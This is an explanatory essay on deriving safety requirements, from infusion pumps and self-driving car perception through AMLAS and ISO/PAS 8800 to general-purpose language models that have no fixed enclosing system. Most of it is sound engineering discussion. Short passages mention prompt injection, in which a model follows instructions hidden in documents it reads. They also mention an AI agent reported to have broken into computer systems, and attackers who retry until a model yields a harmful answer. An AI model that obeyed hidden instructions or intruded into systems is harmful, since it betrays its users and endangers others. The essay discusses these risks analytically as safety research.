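# Deriving safety requirements for general-purpose AI models when there is no enclosing system

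## Hazards, safety requirements and the system they belong to

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping the harm a product can do within limits that people accept. Safety engineers work on aircraft, reactors, railway signals and medical devices, and increasingly on products with machine-learning components. Much of their work is deriving safety requirements, the conditions that a product and each of its parts must meet. They ask what could go wrong when particular people use the product in a particular place, then work back from the answer to requirements for the parts. This method is poorly suited to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, because developers supply them for uses that nobody has fixed in advance. The terms engineers use to discuss this problem are older than these models, and most have exact meanings.

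### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines the basic terms for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

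A syringe pump, for example, is a bedside machine that slowly pushes a syringe's plunger so that a drug enters a patient's vein at a set rate. These pumps can have a fault that eCampusOntario, a Canadian online-learning body, describes as "key bounce", in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 mL per hour starts an infusion at 100. The start of that infusion is a hazardous event. Whether harm follows depends on the drug, the patient, and whether somebody reads the display in time.

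Engineers also use the word hazard in a second, narrower sense. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a UK Ministry of Defence standard for contractors, defines a hazard as a physical situation or state of a system that may lead to an accident. The opioid in the syringe is already a hazard by the ISO/IEC definition, while by the ministry's definition the hazard is the state in which the pump delivers ten times the prescribed rate. The narrower sense is more useful for deriving requirements because the pump's designer cannot take away the drug but can do something about that state.

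The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Calling a product safe therefore requires first deciding how much risk to tolerate, and under the guide that decision depends on the given context and the current values of society. A risk acceptance criterion is the rule that records the decision. The Ministry of Defence called such rules tolerability criteria and allowed them to be either quantitative or qualitative. It also required its contractors to reduce every risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

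### Boundary and operating environment

The same standard defines a system as a combination of elements, "with defined boundaries", that people use together in a defined operating environment to perform a given task. The elements, or components, can include staff and procedures as well as equipment. The operating environment is all the external conditions the system is exposed to.

The boundary of a system is a choice, and the FDA, the US medical device regulator, draws it widely in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps. The system there includes the pump, the whole fluid path from the syringe to the patient, any connected network, the user, the patient and the environment of use. The FDA's list of the most frequent problems suggests why, since it includes not only broken components and failed batteries but also use errors that arise from instructions, training and the user interface, which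 an engineer looking only at the machine could easily miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that one cause of failure in complex systems is a boundary drawn too narrowly, around only the equipment or, with AI, only the algorithm.

ISO/IEC tell engineers to identify the likely users first, then the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and only then the hazards. Engineers then estimate each risk, compare it with what is tolerable, and reduce it if it is too high. Foreseeable misuse covers predictable uses that the supplier did not intend, such as silencing an alarm that goes off too often. Deliberate harm has usually been left to another profession. Habli (2025) writes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that engineers treat unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. This division of labour does not work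 well for general-purpose models, because much of the worry about them concerns people who mean to do harm with them.

### How a component gets its requirement

A safety requirement is a requirement that, once met, contributes to the safety of the system or to the evidence for it. Most start at the level of the whole system. For the pump, one might be that no patient receives a drug at ten times the prescribed rate. Engineers then divide the requirement among the parts, which is called allocation. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current edition of the British defence standard, requires contractors to do this explicitly, and a part that performs a safety function gets a minimum level of integrity or a maximum probability of failure. Every requirement should also trace back to a system-level hazard. If one does not, the contractor may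 have to reopen the hazard analysis to look for a missed hazard.

Infusion pump makers can choose from many safety features. *How Safety Features Make or Break Infusion Pump Design*, a trade article in ONdrugDelivery, lists detection of a blocked line, an alarm for a plunger that has come loose, and a control that requires two distinct actions to change the infusion rate.

Some invented numbers show how the division works. Suppose that a hospital will accept one uncorrected tenfold overdose in ten million infusions; that is its risk acceptance criterion. Suppose also that key bounce produces such an error once in 10,000 infusions, and that trained nurses, reading the display back, catch nine errors in ten. One infusion in 100,000 still runs at the wrong rate, which is a hundred times too many. The remaining work falls to a piece of software that compares the rate with a list of permitted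 doses, and this software may miss at most one error in a hundred. (The sum assumes that the nurse and the software fail independently of each other.)

If the same pump is used at home, where the patient's relatives catch only half of the errors, one infusion in 20,000 goes wrong before the software intervenes, and the dose check may miss no more than one error in 500. The requirement is five times as strict although the software is the same, and nobody could have found either figure by studying the software alone.

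Aviation authorities build this dependence into their procedures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific aircraft. They add that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements, and that the failures have all been in requirements that did not cover the hazards. The claim is sweeping, but it fits their example of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. If the claim is even roughly right, deriving the requirements is the part of the work most likely to go wrong, even when the system is known in detail.

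### The safety case

In many industries, a safety case is the document used to persuade people that the safety requirements are the right ones and that the product meets them. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

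The standard definition, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2007, describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must persuade readers, through sound reasoning they can follow, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The 2023 edition omits "operating" but keeps "given" in both places. A safety case for a pump on an intensive-care ward therefore does not cover the same pump in a patient's kitchen, although it may supply much of the material for a new safety case there.

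In a safety case, a claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept, for instance that key bounce cannot cause a tenfold overdose. Test results, calculations and records from wards are evidence for the claim, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. A thousand successful keypad tests prove little if they all used a new keypad and the fault comes with wear, so the author has to address that in the argument. Readers easily confuse two of the claims that a British defence safety case has to support. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's own procedure, calls for evidence that the requirements have been met and, separately, for evidence that the set of requirements is valid, meaning that thorough analysis produced it and that it matches the system as built.

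Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend the method in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, but they concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works and cite critics who think it gives false assurance. Most practitioners nonetheless consider it effective.

### Models without a fixed use

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and its developer supplies it without specifying which ones it will be used for. The best known are large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. The same model can translate a letter, write a program, explain a diagnosis or plan a journey, depending on what the user types. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. Buhl and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

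These models reach people in several ways, and how much the developer knows about the setting varies greatly among them. In a chat product, the developer runs the whole service, writing the interface, setting the account rules and filtering inputs and outputs if it chooses, but it does not know what users will do with the answers. Other companies, called integrators, build the model into their own products by sending it requests through a programming interface, or API. The developer can usually still see these requests, but not the rest of the product or the people it affects.

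Other developers publish the weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further where the developer cannot see what they do, and the developer cannot recall it. A model can also work as an agent, inside a program that lets it run code, browse websites or send messages over many steps with little supervision. Agents can be built on any of the other routes, but their outputs are actions, which may take effect without anyone reading them first.

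Suppose an integrator builds a general-purpose model into a tool that calculates infusion rates for nurses. The model now has an enclosing system, with users, a ward, a hazard and a tolerable rate of overdoses. From these the integrator can derive a requirement on the model, for instance by using AMLAS, a published method for machine-learning components. But the model's developer may never hear of the tool, and the same model may also be used to answer questions about tax law, where the hazard does not exist and the requirement would make no sense. Some writers therefore distinguish upstream safety, which is the developer's responsibility, from downstream safety, which is the responsibility of those who build on the model.

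Developers have still taken up the safety case. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have published safety case templates for frontier models, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular model. Buhl and colleagues sketched an early example for an imaginary model, as an illustration and without claiming that such a case would be sound. Anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because tests show that its capabilities stay below certain red lines.

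Most parts of a traditional safety case have a counterpart here, except the given application. Buhl and colleagues define "operational context" broadly, as roughly the setting of use, and expect it often to be widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. They see no need to restrict a safety case to one use. Habli regards the same openness as the obstacle. He argues that analysing risk from hazards is feasible, if challenging, for AI with a specific purpose, but far harder for models that are often presented as independent of any context. He adds that developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose. The disagreement is about whether a description of who can access a model, and how, can replace a description of its use like the one for the pump. It could not have done so in the arithmetic above, because the figure for the dose check came from the nurses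 and the relatives. It might be enough for a harm so large that it hardly matters who the users are.

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed system around it whose hazards could determine its safety requirements. Developers, regulators and researchers have instead used five approaches: contexts of use that the supplier assumes and writes down; threat models that trace a path from an actor or a model behaviour to a harm; capability thresholds at which further safety measures become obligatory; requirements on the service that the developer runs; and general rules of behaviour that a model must follow whatever its use.

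## How a system hazard becomes a requirement on a machine-learning component

Engineers can properly attempt to derive safety requirements for a machine-learning component when it has a known place in a known product. All five approaches are substitutes for that derivation. One well-documented version of the derivation is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that has informed guidance for British defence and the English health service. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in six stages. The first two produce the requirements, and the other four cover the model's data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version with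 a new worked example. Both focus mainly on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labelled with the right answers.

### From the system to the component

Engineers begin stage 1 with four documents. The first contains the system safety requirements, which come from the hazard analysis of the whole product and must identify the specific failure through which the component's output could lead to a hazard. These requirements should also include the risk acceptance criteria, which Hawkins and colleagues would take from the performance of a comparable system, an existing standard, or people who know the setting well. The other three documents describe the operating environment, the system and its architecture, and the component with its inputs and outputs.

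The way a model is used and the system around it can change the requirement. For a model that screens X-ray images for cancer, the engineers have to record whether an independent clinician also examines the images, because a model whose findings nobody checks has to perform better. They also have to list the permitted X-ray machines, since performance varies between types. They then check the system description for other parts that do the same job as the model. A conventional sensor that backs up the model reduces what the model must achieve. A human supervisor can too, although people who supervise machines tend to trust them too much.

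The engineers use all this to derive the requirement allocated to the component. It contains no machine-learning terms and would apply equally to hand-written software. In the guidance's main example, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its object-detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position.

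The example comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which explains the 50 metres. The paper starts with a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It assumes a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road that takes off about 20 km/h every second, and concludes that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. On those figures, the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it did not brake at all. The discrepancy is on the safe side, but the AMLAS guidance repeats the 50 metres without the reasoning, so someone who read only the guidance could not notice it.

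Gauerhof and colleagues added two refinements. The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres, which they judged a sufficient margin. To keep the scenario simple, they assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross, so the analysis excludes cases such as a child running into the road twenty metres before the crossing.

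### From the component to the model

An object detector takes in pixels and outputs labelled rectangles called bounding boxes. In stage 2, engineers translate the allocated requirement into conditions on such outputs. In the guidance, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a requirement that no box be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian.

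Hawkins and colleagues always call for both performance and robustness requirements. A performance requirement sets a measurable level for the outputs. In their crossing example, the model must locate the relevant feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in every frame and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A robustness requirement covers variation in the inputs. In the same example, the model must perform as required across the defined range of lighting and identify a person whatever their pose.

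The distance that a pixel error represents depends on the camera. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 50 degrees, five pixels correspond to about 18 centimetres sideways for a pedestrian 50 metres away, well inside the 50-centimetre margin. For a pedestrian 10 metres away, they correspond to less than 4 centimetres. With a wider lens, five pixels would permit a larger error on the road.

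Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the 10 per cent rule for the people who label the training images. Without it, a labeller could have met another of their rules, that each box contain the whole pedestrian, by drawing boxes so large that they left no free road in the picture. AMLAS reuses the wording of the 10 per cent rule as a requirement on the model. The 5 pixels and the 0.93 do not appear in the earlier paper, and AMLAS gives no derivation for them but includes them to show what a requirement looks like.

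Engineers still have to validate the requirements by checking that a model that met them would provide the safety that the allocated requirement was meant to secure. Usually they either ask domain experts to review the documents or simulate the system with a component that meets the requirements exactly. A simulation could show whether a car whose detector has an accuracy of 0.93 ever hits anyone, but the result depends on which 7 per cent of cases the detector gets wrong, and the person who writes the simulation has to choose them.

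In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent team tried the whole method on SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. The car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this requirement into two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, somebody may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, the driver cannot counteract it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, so the team needed limits on both. The detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and may produce at most one false detection in 1,000 images within 80 metres.

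The SMIRK team used a formal inspection for validation. Reviewers from automotive research and development each read the specification from an assigned point of view, noted problems alone and then compared them in a meeting. Two of the robustness requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance, came out of the inspection. The team took its main accuracy requirement, 93 per cent, from an illustrative figure in the AMLAS example, then confirmed it in its own feasibility analysis and system tests. Those results are evidence that the figure works in the team's simulator, but the team did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

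### From a tolerable rate to a miss rate

The guidance contains no complete sum that leads from a tolerable risk to a figure for the model. The one below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that society accepts at most one hazardous event of this kind in ten million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, where a hazardous event is an encounter in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian in time. A car has such an encounter once in ten hours, or 0.1 times per hour. A second sensor, perhaps a radar, also looks for pedestrians, and it misses 1 in 1,000 of the cases that the camera misses. The rate of hazardous events is then

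encounters per hour × share the camera misses × share of those that the second sensor also misses.

Substituting the figures gives 10⁻⁷ = 0.1 × p × 10⁻³, so p is 10⁻³. The camera and its model together can miss at most one encounter in 1,000. Without the second sensor, the last factor is 1 and p falls to 10⁻⁶, or one encounter in a million.

The miss rate used for the second sensor has to be its rate in cases where the camera has already failed, which may be far higher than its overall rate. If heavy rain impairs both sensors, the radar might miss one in ten of those cases, and the camera's allowance would shrink to one in 100,000. Whether engineers can test the requirement also depends on the allowance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses no more than one encounter in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters in a row without a miss. For one in a million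 they need about three million, which at one encounter every ten hours means 30 million hours of driving.

A detector's accuracy of 0.93 cannot be compared directly with these figures, because it is measured per frame and they are per encounter. At 30 frames a second, a two-second encounter contains 60 frames. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the pedestrian in ten particular frames in a row. If each frame carried an independent 7 per cent chance of a miss, this would happen in about three of every trillion encounters. But suppose the detector misses 7 per cent of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps those in dark coats, and never misses anyone else. Its accuracy per frame is still 0.93, but it misses the pedestrian in seven of every 100 encounters, which is seventy times the rate allowed even with the second sensor.

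Accuracy, as engineers usually define it, also counts the frames in which the detector correctly reports nobody. If 7 per cent of the frames in a test set contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.93. The SMIRK team added a requirement closer to what matters on the road. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images (half a second of their video), the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Converting this requirement on sequences into a rate per encounter would take further assumptions about how the sequences in one encounter are related.

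### Assumption A1.1

In a safety case that follows AMLAS, the top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers record with it an assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly. The component's own argument does not support A1.1. Hawkins and colleagues leave that to the safety case for the whole system, which should provide a full argument and evidence.

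This division of labour is sensible, since people who train detectors can seldom judge braking distances or traffic statistics. But a flawless safety case for a component can still rest on the wrong requirement. In the crossing example, A1.1 assumes that the 50 metres is correct and that nobody crosses elsewhere. In the illustrative calculation, it would assume that the exposure and the second sensor's 1 in 1,000 are correct. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that modern aircraft accidents come from requirements that did not cover the hazards, A1.1 takes for granted the part of the work where mistakes have done the most harm.

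Engineers can find out later that the assumption was false, and AMLAS requires them to pass what they learn about the model's failures back to the system's safety analysis. Paterson and colleagues mention that this happened with a decision-support system for prostate cancer that was already in use. The model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Such cases would have counted as successes under a requirement that covered only the accuracy of diagnoses. The original analysis had not included this hazardous condition, and its discovery led to a review of the hazards.

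### Stop signs and lane markings

Two later examples give more numerical detail. In the first, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The specification uses the term "encompassing system" for the enclosing system. The component recognises traffic signs, and Paterson and colleagues use almost the same example in their journal article.

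The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They use the number of signs along those miles to calculate the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the frame rate and the rules of the car's decision component determine in how many frames the model has to detect it. The car's speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which the model has to do so. The model must therefore detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres on the car's path. The journal version also limits false detections to fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and both versions require the model to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

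These requirements depend heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1 per cent of frames would mean a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision component discards isolated detections. The order of the steps is convincing, but neither publication states how many misses per 1,000 miles are permissible or how many signs the car will encounter, so nobody can check the 95 per cent figure.

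The next step replaces the three requirements with a single one, that the model reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another, so the engineers must show that a model with a score of 0.90 would meet all three original requirements. For the distance requirement, both publications propose to show that a box bad enough to fail the score requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this is the converse of what the argument needs, which is that any model that meets the score requirement also meets the distance limit.

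ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report back to the team responsible for the vehicle if the component does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of its inputs. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. If the car may encounter thicker fog than that, another part of the car has to handle it.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives many of the numbers that the stop-sign example lacks. The system it studies keeps a car centred in its lane on an American highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). A model finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to work out the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

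| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

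Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Between the perception and model levels, Shahbeigi and colleagues added requirements on the machine-learning component as a whole. One of these excludes very short detections, because the shortest marking on the road is 30 centimetres long and anything shorter is probably debris or worn paint.

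A single bad frame does little harm here, so the required accuracy depends on how errors persist across frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that errors in successive frames are related and compound over time, with an amplification factor of 1.05, and they required the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gave a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. However, they set the requirement at 0.889, explaining that they balanced the derived figure against protections elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. They leave the full derivations to a later paper. The adjustment raises the permitted error rate from 2.7 to 11.1 per cent, about four times as much, at the step where the model's requirement was supposed to follow most strictly from the system's.

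The derivation also has two smaller flaws. The study sets a limit of 0.798 on the proportion of frames in which the model detects nothing. This limit comes from requiring 94 such frames in a row to have a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, assuming the frames are independent, but the accuracy calculation assumed they are not. The last requirement applies a 0.66-metre limit to a squared error, which is measured in square metres. A model that was always wrong by 0.81 metres would satisfy this requirement but violate the perception requirement it was derived from.

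The study is still the most complete of these examples, because a reader can trace each figure back to a hazard and see which steps relied on judgement. Shahbeigi and colleagues also separate random errors, which they give a probability, from failures that recur whenever a particular input appears, which they require developers to eliminate. A single percentage would mix the two. If validation finds a reproducible failure, the team must repeat the safety process. The detector that always misses dark coats would have this second kind of failure, however good its average. For robustness, they divide the whole operating environment into parts, such as sun and rain, and attach the performance requirements to each part.

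### The semantic gap

It is hard to write down everything that people want a perception or decision component to do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between the intended and the specified functionality the semantic gap. It traces the gap to an environment too complex and changeable to describe completely, to the complexity of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. For example, a human driver uses a great deal of unstated knowledge at a crossing. When the system replaces the driver, engineers have to state that knowledge or find some other way to get it into the car.

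Burton and colleagues argue that training a model on examples shifts the problem from specifying the behaviour in advance to demonstrating that what the model learned matches what its engineers intended. Developers can collect pictures of pedestrians instead of defining what a pedestrian is, but the match can be erratic. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

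Developers can narrow the gap by limiting the system's task, for instance by confining a car to mapped districts, though the product then does less. The SMIRK team restricted their car to ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case. It drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

When developers don't write a requirement down, the data determine it by default. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, describe "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify, so what the model learns depends on the people who label the images. The survey cites an experiment in which participants labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81 per cent consistent with their own earlier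 labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

Gauerhof and colleagues compared JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, with their written requirements and found several gaps. The videos contained no British pelican crossings, no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. They also lacked people with disabilities and had too little variety of skin colour. Most of the pedestrians were much closer to the car than 50 metres. The detector that the researchers trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and of 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who tend to be furthest away. The written requirements exposed faults that a good score on the same videos could have hidden.

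The rarity of accidents and near-accidents makes the problem worse, because developers still have to show that the system controls them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but developers need concrete requirements to show this control, and usually more examples than occur naturally. In the traffic-sign use case, Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images of German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. Too few of them show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. They also have too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merge these signs into a single class, which balances the data but changes what the model has to recognise.

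Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that AMLAS, like its companion method for whole systems, gives no detailed guidance on how to write ML safety requirements, judge them or show that they trace back to the system. Their criticism carries more weight because Hawkins helped design both methods. They add that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, because much depends on the context. Paterson and colleagues also list how to define precise metrics as an open question. They state that their work mainly concerns traditional machine-learning components, such as neural networks that classify images, and not large language models, whose developers usually lack the system documents needed to begin stage 1.

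## Where the derivation fails when the model itself is the product

The classical derivation requires the hazards of a system, a description of its operating environment, an architecture, a role for the model within that architecture, and a risk acceptance criterion. An integrator who builds a dosing tool for one hospital can find all of these, but a developer who sells only a general-purpose model has none of them, and some are harder to supply than others.

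### The missing inputs

Unlike a pump delivering ten times the prescribed rate, a language model that outputs "100 mL per hour" is not in a hazardous state, because the text might go to a pump, into an exam paper or nowhere. The model's developer can list harms, such as poisoning or fraud, but the steps between the output and the harm happen inside products that other people will build.

Starting from the model's possible failures is no easier. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that conventional engineers design a product to a precise specification and can then search it for hazards systematically, for instance by asking how each part might fail. A large language model has no full specification that defines failure. Its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover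 afterwards what it can do. Some weaknesses appear only in tests that resemble real use. One is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page or document it reads.

The model's environment has no clear boundary either. Engineers could describe a traffic-sign detector's environment as ranges of rain, fog and glare, and attach a requirement to each. Text has no comparable scales, and a model's behaviour varies with the wording of the request, so a good answer to one phrasing is limited evidence that the model will answer another well. The environment also includes whatever people do with the answer. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, for defining a system as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out users, and therefore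 measures such as training, work instructions and bans on particular uses. The criticism is fair, but a developer who included the users of a general-purpose model in the system would have to include most of society.

In the self-driving car calculation, a known architecture with a second sensor relaxed the camera's requirement a thousandfold. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot relax its requirements by counting on a pharmacist or proofreader to catch errors, because there may not be one. Even in a plant that engineers can visit, some important checks are undocumented. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a chemical company that built a central control room and got less control from it than expected. Experienced operators had been noticing new smells and sounds as they walked around the plant, which they could no longer do from the control room.

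The integrator has the opposite difficulty. It knows the architecture but does not control the model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. The integrator's customers may then be using a different configuration from the one it assessed.

The model's role changes with the tools it has. An error that would be bad advice in a chat window can become a mistaken payment when an agent has access to a bank account. In July 2026, Scimex, a science news service, published an expert's comment on an agent that had broken into several computer systems. The expert warned that changing an agent's tools, access, time or safeguards could greatly change its behaviour. Roles also change within a single product, since successful software, as Shaw describes, tends to take on new responsibilities. She argues that people should demand more confidence in software as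 the consequences of failure grow and as it becomes more automated, because automation makes a person less likely to notice a problem and step in.

The remaining gap is the risk acceptance criterion. Engineers can compare a self-driving car with a careful human driver, but a model meant for every setting has no obvious benchmark. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often fall back on showing that an AI system is no worse than the human or automated process it replaces, although many of those processes were never formally certified. In one respect this gap is the easiest to fill, because anyone can propose a number. Buhl and colleagues propose one in their sketch, but only for events that kill at least a thousand people. Their figure doesn't cover single overdoses, and nobody can divide a tolerable total among uses that haven't been listed.

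### A limit on drug-dose errors

An illustration with invented numbers shows what these gaps do to a requirement. A model answers questions about drug doses, and society will accept at most one harmful error per million queries reaching a patient. The permitted error rate is then

tolerated harmful errors per query ÷ average number of patients whom each error reaches.

Suppose that at most one error per million queries may reach a patient. If a pharmacist reads every answer and catches 99 per cent of the errors, the model may err once in 10,000 queries. If patients act on the answers themselves, it may err only once in a million. A novelist who needs a plausible overdose for a character puts no patient at risk, so for that use this calculation sets no limit on the error rate.

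| Use of the answer | Patients reached per error | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist checks it | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A patient acts on it unchecked | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A hospital applies it unchecked to 100 patients | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| A novelist puts it in a story | 0 | No limit |

A developer who wants one requirement that is valid for all four uses has to take the strictest, which is one error in 100 million. Adding a fifth use can tighten that figure but never relax it. The developer can be sure that any figure is strict enough only if the list of uses is closed, because otherwise the next integrator may apply each answer to 1,000 patients and need a stricter one.

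Choosing an extremely strict figure to be safe also greatly increases the testing required. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model errs no more than once in 10,000 queries, testers need about 30,000 answers without a harmful error. If a pharmacist takes one minute to grade each answer, that is 500 hours. Showing a rate of one in a million would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person, and one in 100 million would take nearly 3,000 years. A developer could reduce errors by having the model decline more questions about doses, but then the pharmacist and the novelist using the model would lose useful answers because of a use unrelated to theirs.

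The measured error rate also depends on the use. Suppose the model errs on one in 1,000 questions about children's doses and almost never on questions about adults' doses. In a general hospital where one question in 20 concerns a child, its error rate is one in 20,000, which is half the limit for answers that a pharmacist checks. In a children's hospital with an equally careful pharmacist, its error rate is one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The developer cannot state the model's required or actual error rate without assuming some population of questions.

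### Errors, misuse and shared faults

In all of these uses the harm comes from a mistake, so a more accurate model would reduce it, even if nobody can say how much accuracy is enough. When the user means harm, a more accurate model increases it. A poisoner who asks how much of a drug is fatal benefits from a correct answer as much as a pharmacist who wants to stay below that amount. The requirements in the road examples were nearly all minimums. Protecting people from the poisoner would require a maximum on the same ability in the same model, which can contradict the minimum the pharmacist needs.

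The effect of checking outputs also reverses when the user is an attacker. A pharmacist who catches 99 of every 100 errors makes the model's mistakes a hundred times less harmful, but an attacker who can recognise a useful answer discards the failures and tries again. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. A 99 per cent failure rate, which would disqualify any medical product, therefore gives rather little protection against an attacker willing to keep trying.

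A different problem arises when many organisations build on one model and therefore share its faults. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each ask the same model 1,000 questions a day about drug doses, that the model gets one answer in 10,000 wrong, and that pharmacists catch 99 per cent of the errors. Across all the hospitals, one error a day reaches a patient. If the errors are spread evenly, each hospital sees one about every three years.

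Now suppose the model makes all 36,500 of the year's errors on one day because of a faulty update, and all of them concern one common drug. The annual error rate is the same, but 365 patients receive a wrong dose in a single day. Most hospitals would see no cases, and the others might attribute theirs to bad luck. Each hospital's analysis could be correct within its scope, but none would cover an event on this scale.

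Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that, as Shaw recounts, caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. Estimates of the damage exceed five billion dollars. The company found the flaw within hours, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, so the disruption lasted days. CrowdStrike had validated its last code release months earlier and did not regard the new file as code.

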